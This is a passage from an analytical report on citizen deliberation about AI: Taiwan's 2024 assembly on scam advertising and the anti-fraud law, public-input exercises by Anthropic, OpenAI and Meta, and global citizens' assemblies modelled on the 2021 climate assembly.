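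Polis then looks for statements that every group likes. For each group it calculates

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2),

and it multiplies the results together. (The added numbers stop a statement with only two or three votes from getting a perfect score.) Suppose one group has 100 voters and another has 20. Statement X wins 90 votes in the large group and four in the small one, while statement Y wins 70 and 15. X is more popular overall, with 78 per cent against 71. But X scores only 0.20 and Y scores 0.51, so Polis ranks Y higher.

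This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one. It also favours statements that nobody strongly opposes, which may be too vague to guide a law. As in any open consultation, the people who vote may not be representative of the public.

### The Alignment Assemblies

In May 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Alignment Assemblies, a project of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. According to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*, the purpose was to keep the use of AI consistent with people's interests. That June, the non-profit had Americans rank priorities for AI safety.

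The ministry held its first workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023, combining Polis with face-to-face discussion. Tang later told AI companies that the workshops had helped write a "constitutional" document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. If so, they directly affected a product. But the conclusions summarised in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* are so general (for example, that AI will change working conditions and people will need to keep learning) that it is hard to see how they would change the way a developer trains a model.

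For the March 2024 event the ministry switched from Polis to a Deliberative Poll.

### From 200,000 text messages to 447 participants

The ministry ran the event with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. In February seven scholars reviewed the reading material and suggested experts. The ministry then used 111, the short number for official government texts in Taiwan, to send 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers. This was sensible because people might have taken an invitation from an unknown number for a scam.

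Fewer than one in 100 of the people contacted replied. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the official report on the event, records 1,760 valid responses. The organisers drew a sample from these, balanced by age, gender and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately through companies and social networks.

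The participants were unusually well educated and used to computers, although Tang has called them a microcosm of the population. About 88 per cent had been to college. The organisers had wanted 53.6 per cent to need a computer or the internet at work, to match the workforce, but 92.7 per cent did. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which could not correct for either imbalance. Hardly any people who rarely go online seem to have taken part, and they may be easier to fool with a deepfake.

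The event took up one Saturday afternoon, 23 March. Participants met by video in 44 groups of about ten, 12 of them made up of digital practitioners. There were two sessions, each opening with a video of about four and a half minutes, and each group sent its most important questions to a panel of experts. The groups covered four topics:

1. Should platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
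2. How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to "information integrity", meaning the accuracy and reliability of information?
3. How should they use AI to help users maintain it?
4. How should they use AI to raise standards?

The introductory material covered deepfakes and forged celebrity videos, but fraudulent advertising was not a separate topic. Three of the four questions also presupposed that platforms should use AI to solve the problem.

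### Agreement that was there at the start

The table gives the share of participants who supported some of the proposals. The "before" figures are calculated from the changes the ministry published.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
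| Substantial fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Suspend users who severely break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Tang's figure of 85 per cent fits several of these results. Tang also says that participants "discovered common ground", but most of it existed before they met. Of the 17 proposals in the ministry's results, 14 lost support during the afternoon. An ordinary survey in February would have found slightly more support for tough rules.

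Some of the agreement was also shallow. In the survey, 85.3 per cent wanted platforms to bear primary responsibility and 86.2 per cent wanted the government to bear it, so at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both. The organisers had posed this as a choice between the two, but because people could agree with both, legislators could not tell from the results which option respondents preferred.

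The big change was on algorithms, where support for publishing details fell by 27.5 points. The ministry does not explain the drop, but participants may have heard that scammers could use the details to avoid detection. This result looks most like an effect of deliberation, because participants went from approving an idea that sounds good to being divided about it. Accounts of Taiwan's success rarely mention it.

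The ministry does not mention a control group, so even this change may be partly due to participants taking the survey twice. Trust in the ministry also rose by nine points, to 68 per cent, which any body that commissions a deliberation would welcome regardless of what happened to the recommendations.

### Whose ideas became law

Tang has said that the policies "were not my ministerial ideas" but "people's ideas", which is difficult to accept given what Tang told American visitors a few days before the event. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang explained that Taiwan's law on investment scams already made Facebook liable for a victim's losses if it knowingly carried the deepfake advertisement. Tang wanted to do the same "for each and every harm". The ministry also planned to use digital signatures to extend identity checks from political advertisers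 to all advertisers that year.

Tang also told the visitors that the ministry would send the results on with the message that people across all parties already wanted an anti-fraud law, "so please pass it". Tang expected to learn which measures people thought proportionate, but also had a policy in mind and was looking for evidence of public support.

The table compares the main measures with the rules that already existed and with the nearest result from the event.

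| Measure | Before 23 March 2024 | Closest result from the event |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms pay scam victims' losses | Already law for investment advertisements | None listed |
| Platforms verify who advertisers are | Law for financial advertisers; ministry planned to cover everyone | None listed |
| Platforms remove scam advertisements within 24 hours of a warning | Already required for investment advertisements | Suspending users who severely break the standards (86.9%) |
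| Fines on platforms | NT$120,000 per violation for investment advertisements | Substantial fines (85.5%) |
| Advertisements disclose AI-generated images of people | Mostly left to platforms' own policies | Labels on AI-generated content (89.7%) |

Chung and Chung reported the fine and the deadline for investment advertisements in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. Parliament had also raised the maximum prison sentence for fraudsters who use deepfakes to seven years, Shan reported in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*.

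The proposals participants rated do not include two ideas that Tang attributes to them: liability for losses, which Tang credits to them most often, and slowing down the connections of platforms that refuse to comply. Participants did ask the experts how Taiwan could enforce penalties on foreign companies, and whether fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. They may also have suggested both ideas in their groups, but the 85 per cent approval among the 447 participants would not cover those suggestions.

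Tang gave a different list of the public's demands on 17 April, at a meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, three demands had overwhelming support: marking AI-generated answers and citing their sources, suspending accounts that keep posting deceptive content, and adding watermarks or similar signatures to AI-generated media. The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google had started requiring labels for realistic AI-generated content on YouTube the month before, but could not yet say when it would penalise creators who ignored the rule. As a result of the meeting, Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to let the ministry's AI evaluation centre test their models, according to a ministry statement.

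The timing of the law is more favourable to Tang. Writing in the Taipei Times that April, the legal scholar Lo Cheng-chung reported that the Cabinet had convened ministries early in the month to draft a dedicated anti-fraud law. This was shortly after the deliberation, so the deliberation's results could have influenced the text. Lo, however, cited European and British law as models and did not mention the event. The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July. Tang sometimes says that a law regulated the advertisements two months after the deliberation. It took four months, though Tang notes that parliament had also passed a law on digital signatures in May.

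Internal Meta documents suggest that officials' frustration with the company also led Taiwan to adopt stricter rules. Reuters described the documents in late 2025 in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). After the 2023 law on financial advertisers, Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, who responded in 2024 by demanding that platforms verify every advertiser. The documents also suggest that Meta had not complied with the 2023 law, although Tang had told the American visitors that Facebook "complied magically" with it.

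Voters also needed little persuading. Telecom and online fraud made up 18 to 31 per cent of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners. No party had a majority in parliament, so Tang may be right that proof of cross-party support helped the law pass faster. The parties may also not have wanted to be seen voting against a law on scams.

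The rule on disclosing deepfakes in advertisements is the most likely example of participants' views influencing the law. It matches what participants supported, and the ministry connected the two in its report. But the ministry says only that the draft law was in line with public expectations, not that officials wrote or changed the clause because of the participants.

### What happened to fraud

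The ministry told Reuters that scam advertisements impersonating someone had fallen by 94 per cent, and investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent. These figures measure advertisements, so they cannot show how much money people lost.

Other evidence from 2025 conflicts with the claim that the advertisements had vanished. Taiwan's financial regulator recorded 23,330 reports of scam advertisements on Meta and Google in the first five months of the year, 7.1 per cent more than in the same months of 2024, according to the journalist 陳 (2025). People may have become better at reporting, so the number of advertisements could still have fallen. That summer, however, Taipei's city government complained that Meta was missing the 24-hour deadline for removing scam advertisements, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged.

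Losses did fall, and by a lot. Police figures reported by 魯 (2026), in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*, compare the summer of 2026 with August 2024.

| Type of telecom or online fraud | Monthly cases | Monthly losses |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −43% | −71% |
| Fake investments | −83% | −89% |
| Impersonating police or prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Online posts and one-page shops | +56% | +733% |

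Daily losses to fake investments fell from NT$200–300 million to about NT$30 million. Shopping scams have grown enormously but account for only about 9 per cent of the money lost, so they offset little of this drop. Some fraudsters may have moved from investment scams to shopping scams, where each victim loses less.

Much of the improvement came late. In June 2025, when deepfake advertisements had supposedly disappeared, people still lost NT$8.9 billion to fraud. A year later the monthly figure was NT$4.7 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47% 刑事局跨域「聯防阻詐5.5億」* (2026). All these figures come from the police and depend on victims reporting their losses.

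The best evidence that the law mattered comes from Meta's documents, because the company had no reason to flatter Taiwan's government. Staff wrote that regulators had threatened a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam advertisement. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers. In Meta's tests, however, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it. The rest of the fall must have had other causes, or the ministry was counting something different.

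There are many other possible causes. Banks freeze accounts faster and question customers who are about to make suspicious transfers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs scans Meta's platforms with its own AI system, and its public reporting site has led to the removal of more than 500,000 scam advertisements and messages, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud*. Meta also removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, according to a ministry statement. The removals show effort, but also that many scammers were still trying.

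Part of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries. Meta's staff noted that the revenue and the harm moved with the advertisements.

### What another government would need

Taiwan's ministry was in an unusually good position to use the results. Tang, the minister, had commissioned the event and wanted to legislate. The ministry also became the regulator of large advertising platforms in the week of the April meeting, so the companies attending had to take it seriously. Most commissioners of citizens' panels on AI have had neither a bill in preparation nor power over the companies concerned. But the arrangement depended heavily on Tang, who told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two such assemblies a year and left office the following month.

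The university, one of the organisers, had also run online deliberations with Stanford in 2021 and 2022, and the government had a text-message number that people recognised. Another country could gain similar experience and set up a recognised number in a year or two.

Few issues are as convenient for public deliberation as scams. Almost nobody defends them, and foreign companies bore most of the cost of the new rules. Limits on frontier AI would set safety against jobs, medical research and national power, and a government could not count on 90 per cent support before the discussion began. Its minister might also dislike the outcome. Tang told the American visitors that asking frontier laboratories to give up computing power "probably doesn't work in the long term", and preferred to talk about steering AI. A call from participants for a halt would have tested whether the ministry would pass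 on a demand that the minister did not already support.

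## Public input exercises run or paid for by AI companies

AI companies have mostly consulted the public about how their products should behave. Some companies changed a product or a written rule afterwards, which is more than the People's Panel held alongside the Bletchley summit achieved. But the companies chose the questions, and none appears to have let the public decide whether to release a model or how fast to build new ones.

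### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on principles taken from a public vote. They believed it was the first model of its kind, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

Anthropic already trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a "constitution". The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better fits one of the principles. The model then learns to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

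A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter probably excluded many people.

Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a version of Polis, the tool from Taiwan's online consultations. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements, and they contributed 1,127. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that a constitution could not meet. They rejected, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot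 in 2023 had no way to do but an AI agent with access to email now could.

The researchers turned the votes into a constitution in four steps:

1. They scored each statement with Polis's usual method, multiplying its support in one opinion group by its support in the other.
2. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
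3. They merged statements that made the same point.
4. They reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off. More than half of the 275 statements fell short. A majority was not enough to pass a statement, because the smaller group could block it by withholding support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The greater drawback was that the constitution left out whatever the two groups disagreed about, and a developer probably needs the public's guidance most on those subjects.

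Participants did not discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was not a mini-public. They also saw no examples of how a principle would change a chatbot's answers, and did not have to choose between conflicting principles. The finished constitution calls for both the friendliest response and the most objective one, but has no rule for cases where a friendly answer would be biased.

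### How the public's model behaved

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the random seed.

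| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model in about 53 per cent of comparisons, so its advantage on harmlessness was small and only just statistically significant. (Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in one place, but they treat a higher number as better.)

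The bias test gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The public model did better in all nine categories, and its lead was especially large on disability, which fits the principles participants chose. However, the results come from a single pair of models, and a second training run might have produced a different gap.

On political questions, the public model's answers resembled those of both conservative and liberal Americans slightly less than the standard model's did. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. On factual controversies, it was more likely to answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

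These examples suggest that the constitution influenced the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested this for models trained with Constitutional AI.

Anthropic showed that it could train a model on the results of a public vote, but the public model was an experiment rather than a product. In 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It went back to writing the text internally, with help from some outside experts, for the new constitution it published in January 2026, and so kept control of the main document that governs Claude.

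### OpenAI's ten grants

OpenAI began by paying other people to develop methods for public input. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team built a chatbot that talked people through moral dilemmas and summarised their values on cards. Another gave people tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt.

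The Collective Dialogues team asked participants how an AI assistant should handle a sensitive subject, such as vaccines. A language model drafted policy clauses from their answers, experts edited the clauses, and participants voted on the result. Participants grew to like a draft policy more as they rated its clauses. The team looked for policies that people with opposing politics could support. Every guideline it produced with Americans had the support of more than 72 per cent of each of three groups: Democrats, Republicans and independents.

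The method dealt less well with a determined minority. Every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them. One of the most popular clauses, averaging 85 per cent support, was that the policy should be updated regularly, which is sensible but does not help a developer decide what the assistant should say about vaccines.

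The ten teams also learned that a company can easily misread the public. Opinions often changed from one day to the next. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and also tended to approve of how AI models behave. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, found that speech recognition software worked poorly with Tagalog and other local languages, which made it hard to record what some participants said.

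OpenAI published the teams' code and lessons but reported no change to a model. It announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its products. The team had two members in January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

### Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec

The following year, the new team's work led OpenAI to change its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

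Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

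The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI deliberately picked contentious prompts, so agreement on everyday requests may be higher. But the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may be due to that training and not a sign that participants would have approved of the written rules.

OpenAI looked for possible amendments in two ways. An AI model searched the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. A researcher also read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. The researcher noticed things the AI model missed, for instance that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading explanations one by one would take far too long with many more participants.

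OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and published what it had considered. This counts as uptake because outsiders can trace a change in a written rule to participants' preferences. None of the other company exercises has left such a clear record.

However, OpenAI kept the final decision at every stage. It did not ask participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant. It also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up in the Model Spec, especially those that apply across its whole platform. This caution is reasonable, because someone who likes a persuasive political answer in one conversation may not have considered the effect of millions of people receiving one, and OpenAI cited mass manipulation as a risk. But it means the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI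 also acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate enough, because people would find it hard to understand.

### What Meta did after its forums

Participants in Meta's forums talk to each other, unlike the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the public's views as complementing those of experts and academics. The table shows the changes Meta has credited to four of its forums.

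| Forum | Participants | Changes Meta credits to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying in virtual worlds, 2022 | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | "Mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection |
| Chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Notices to users, approach to chatbot memory, more neutral default style |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 in five countries | None named |
| AI agents, with five other companies, 2025 | 503 in two countries | None named |

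Mute assist is the most specific example, since Meta says the forum played a direct role in adding it. Meta has not published the internal decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have built the tool anyway.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. But the discussions raised support for that proposal significantly only in Spain, while support for the version with a delete button rose in three of the four countries. These changes are therefore stronger evidence for adding a delete button than for giving a notice. Meta mentions that people wanted control over personalisation, but notifications are the only feature it names in response.

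When the 2024 results came out, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would share more about how it was using the forums. The lab also planned calls to tell participants from every past forum how Meta had responded. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated 17 months after the event, lists what participants wanted without naming anything the company did about it. Meta says forums deal with long-term questions, so their influence may take time to appear. That is plausible for broad principles, but less plausible for the finding that people want agents to ask clarifying questions, which a developer could act on within weeks.

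In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can film and interpret what the wearer sees. Support for glasses that record only when the user tells them to rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. (These figures are for participants only, with nothing subtracted for the control group.)

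The proposals about recording took the wearer's point of view, using phrases such as "my environment" and "without my involvement". But at least for now, most people will encounter AI glasses when someone else is wearing them. Participants repeatedly raised bystanders' privacy, but none of these proposals offered the option of recording other people only with their consent. The forum gave Meta clear advice on how to satisfy its customers, but much less on its obligations to other people.

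Of the participants, 67.9 per cent wanted to let individuals decide how to use the glasses in public, and 38.9 per cent supported a decision by government. Only 24.3 per cent wanted no rules at all, down from 35.8 per cent. Both Meta and a regulator could cite these results, Meta to oppose regulation and the regulator to support it.

### The industry-wide forum on AI agents

The same month, Stanford held a Deliberative Poll on AI agents for six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that non-profits and academics, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing and that some of them answered participants' questions. Their involvement made the forum less dependent on any one company than Meta's own events.

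Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it instead of guessing from their location or language.

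People's preference for being asked questions is the most useful result, because a company might easily have assumed they would find the questions annoying. The other findings are close to what most developers would have expected. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, such as security and privacy. That may well be true, but confirming existing priorities doesn't change what a company does. Neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that any of the six altered.

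Stanford planned a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. Stanford does not seem to have published the results by early December. The second forum could improve on the first if, before the discussion, each company named a decision it had not yet made.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

For its largest consultation, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Participants had no discussion with one another. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Saffron Huang, who had worked on the 2023 public constitution at the Collective Intelligence Project, led the study at Anthropic.

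Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The most common worries were unreliable output (26.7 per cent), jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent) and loss of human autonomy (21.9 per cent). Existential risk came up in 6.7 per cent of interviews, less often than the complaint that AI is too restricted (11.7 per cent).

The low figure for existential risk does not show that the public is unconcerned. Everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude, and the interviewer asked first what they hoped AI would do for them and then what might get in the way. In the Quinnipiac poll, which asked Americans directly about threats to human survival, 73 per cent were concerned. The interviews are better at showing the reasons behind people's preferences. For instance, some people who first asked for help with email turned out to want more time with their families.

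Anthropic said the interviews would inform how it builds Claude and announced a follow-up study on users' wellbeing, but did not name any change to the model. The company also ran a conventional survey of 51,993 Americans, which included people who do not use AI. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). The company deserves credit for publishing a result that weakens its own claim to make such decisions. It described policy proposals it had made, including independent safety tests and government power to block dangerous models, as relevant to the findings, but did not say that the survey had led to them.

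### Whether the companies are buying approval

Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make the most important choices about AI in private, and that they have financial and political incentives to speed up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. None of OpenAI's public exercises asked people whether they accepted that trade-off.

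Survey results may well depend on who writes the questions. In Anthropic's survey, 27 per cent put slowing AI development among the three most important steps for making AI benefit humanity. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Respondents to the first question had to weigh slowing down against legal liability and other popular measures, while the second question presented a pause as the way to get safeguards. To learn how the public would trade speed against safety, a company would need to have people discuss both versions.

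Companies also have a commercial reason to consult people. Fishkin said the industry-wide forum was "building trust" as well as better technology. In July 2026 his Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab invited industry leaders to a symposium on the obstacles people face in adopting AI, according to the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*. Some of those obstacles, such as poor explanations, are worth removing. But some people understand the product and do not want it, and their objections are unlikely to get much support at an event about adoption.

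The companies reply that they never meant to replace elected government. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reported that OpenAI called its efforts "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation. Tyna Eloundou, of OpenAI's Collective Alignment team, accepted that many people would call the goal a "moonshot", and her colleague Teddy Lee said that outside views could reveal the company's blind spots. Meta's Kris Rose thought it fair to ask whether a company was truly committed to using the results, but told Democracy Technologies that Meta's commitment was "very real". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* offers a more practical defence, arguing that companies are already deploying agents, so decisions about them get made whether or not anyone consults the public.

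These replies are convincing about product behaviour. OpenAI changed written rules because of what people preferred, which is the opposite of legitimation. But the replies do not answer the complaint about release and pace, because consulting the public on how products behave can make a company look democratic in general. Huang and colleagues warned that their own work did not cover organisational or governance decisions and might distract people from them. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* overstates the 2023 exercise by describing it as gathering 1,000 people "to draft a constitution". The participants voted separately, and researchers assembled the text.

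A company could choose to give outsiders a binding say. Meta has promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. However, the board is made up of appointed experts and public figures, not citizens chosen by lot, and a ruling on one post affects Meta's business far less than a delayed model would. A company that paused alone might also lose ground to its rivals, which is one reason Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

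Confidentiality is another obstacle, since a decision to release a model may depend on test results that a company will not show the public. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent members of the public in such cases. However, an agent in their experiments gained influence when it was instructed to talk more or cooperate less. The system's designer would therefore help decide how much each person's opinion counted, and if the test results were secret, the designer would probably be the company.

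## Citizen deliberation linked to AI summits and the United Nations

OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted people in many countries, but each company decided for itself what to do with the answers. A public body would be a more suitable recipient, but for AI it is hard to say which one. A national citizens' assembly can report to the government that writes the country's laws. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a citizens' jury in Kenya cannot tell either country how to regulate them, even if Kenyans lose their jobs because of the models. A global assembly would have no world electorate to give it authority and no world government to receive its report. The United Nations can bring states together, but it cannot order a company to delay a model.

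Organisers have tried to link citizens' panels to meetings where governments already discuss AI, mainly the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and, since July 2026, a UN forum.

### Five designs

In a 2024 options report, Connected by Data, which set up the People's Panel alongside the Bletchley summit, described five designs for citizen deliberation. The comparison in this table is based on how similar exercises have gone.

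| Design | Cost | Speed | Who takes part | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' review of a summit or scientific report | Low | Weeks | A small panel, perhaps from one country | Officials at the event, if they have agreed to listen |
| Independent global assembly | High, because of interpreters and local hosts | Many months | A small group that resembles the world's population | None, unless an institution offers one |
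| Local dialogues around the world | Low for each, high in total | Months | Many people, but mostly those who choose to come | Local bodies; for global ones, someone has to combine the results |
| Online process that collects and sorts opinions | Low per person | Weeks | Possibly thousands, but nobody who is offline | Whoever commissions it |
| AI questions added to other deliberations | Lowest | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Often the clearest, if the host already has a commissioner |

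Having a national assembly on health spend a day on AI may be both the cheapest design and the most influential, because a ministry is already waiting for the assembly's report. But a day is too short for a difficult subject, and a health ministry has no power over frontier models. An independent global assembly could spend weeks on these models and include people from countries that no AI company has consulted, though it would then have to find someone willing to act on its conclusions.

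### Drawing 100 people from the whole world

A global assembly on AI would have a precedent. In 2021 a group of civil society organisations held an online Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, timed for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its 100 members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the assembly and makes many criticisms, which are more convincing because Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

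No register of the world's population exists, so the organisers drew places before people:

1. A program picked 100 points on the map at random. Densely populated areas had a higher chance, and a cap stopped the largest countries from getting too many.
2. The organisers found a local organisation near each point, called a community host. The hosts recruited 675 possible members between them, from within 200 kilometres of their points.
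3. A second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the 100 together matched the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on climate change.

China and India got 18 seats each, the United States five and Indonesia four. With 100 seats for about eight billion people, each seat represents about 80 million people, so most small countries get none. A country of ten million has roughly a 12 per cent chance of a single seat. Belgium got one, but the Bahamas, Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, did not. The same lottery for AI would give Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, about a one in four chance of a seat. Curato and colleagues recommend ensuring that the worst affected areas have members. For AI, organisers would first have to decide which areas those are.

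Judged by demographics, the lottery worked well. Half the members were women, and 32 had never been to school or had left before the age of 12, almost exactly the world share. A letter with a link to an online questionnaire, like EPFL's in Switzerland, would probably have missed most people with so little schooling.

Recruitment was less random than the choice of places. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and the people they recruited, but some hosts chose friends, colleagues or people they knew from language courses, for practical reasons. Pandemic rules prevented door-to-door visits in many places, and a host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to invite random people to a political event. As a result, people who already knew someone in a civil society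 group had a better chance of a seat.

This may have narrowed the discussion. When hosts recruited the 100 members, 32 said that climate change was not a global crisis. Yet the researchers found no climate denial or fundamental criticism of capitalism in the small-group discussions they analysed. They suspect that the choice of expert evidence limited what members discussed. People may also be reluctant to challenge an event that an acquaintance invited them to.

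### Interpreters and internet connections

Members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64 per cent of them needed an interpreter. English was the common language, so English speakers heard the experts and facilitators directly while everyone else depended on interpreters. The quality of interpretation varied a lot. One member from South Asia understood enough Hindi to notice that another member's interpreter was giving opinions that member had not expressed. In other groups, interpreters reduced members' long comments to a sentence.

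Translation problems could be worse in a discussion of AI, because terms such as "alignment" and "open weights" have no settled translation in many languages. Organisers could let people who share a language deliberate together and translate only their conclusions, as Curato and colleagues suggest for some sessions. But members would then hear from fewer people in other parts of the world, and hearing from them is much of the reason for holding a global assembly.

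Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others, though all of them received $600. Some joined from their kitchen tables, while others had to find a generator or travel at night to a town with a reliable connection. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

### What the climate talks did with the result

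Members presented an interim People's Declaration in Glasgow on 1 November 2021, less than four months after the location lottery. UN secretary-general António Guterres endorsed the assembly, and its organisers spoke at five events in the zone reserved for accredited delegates. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy.

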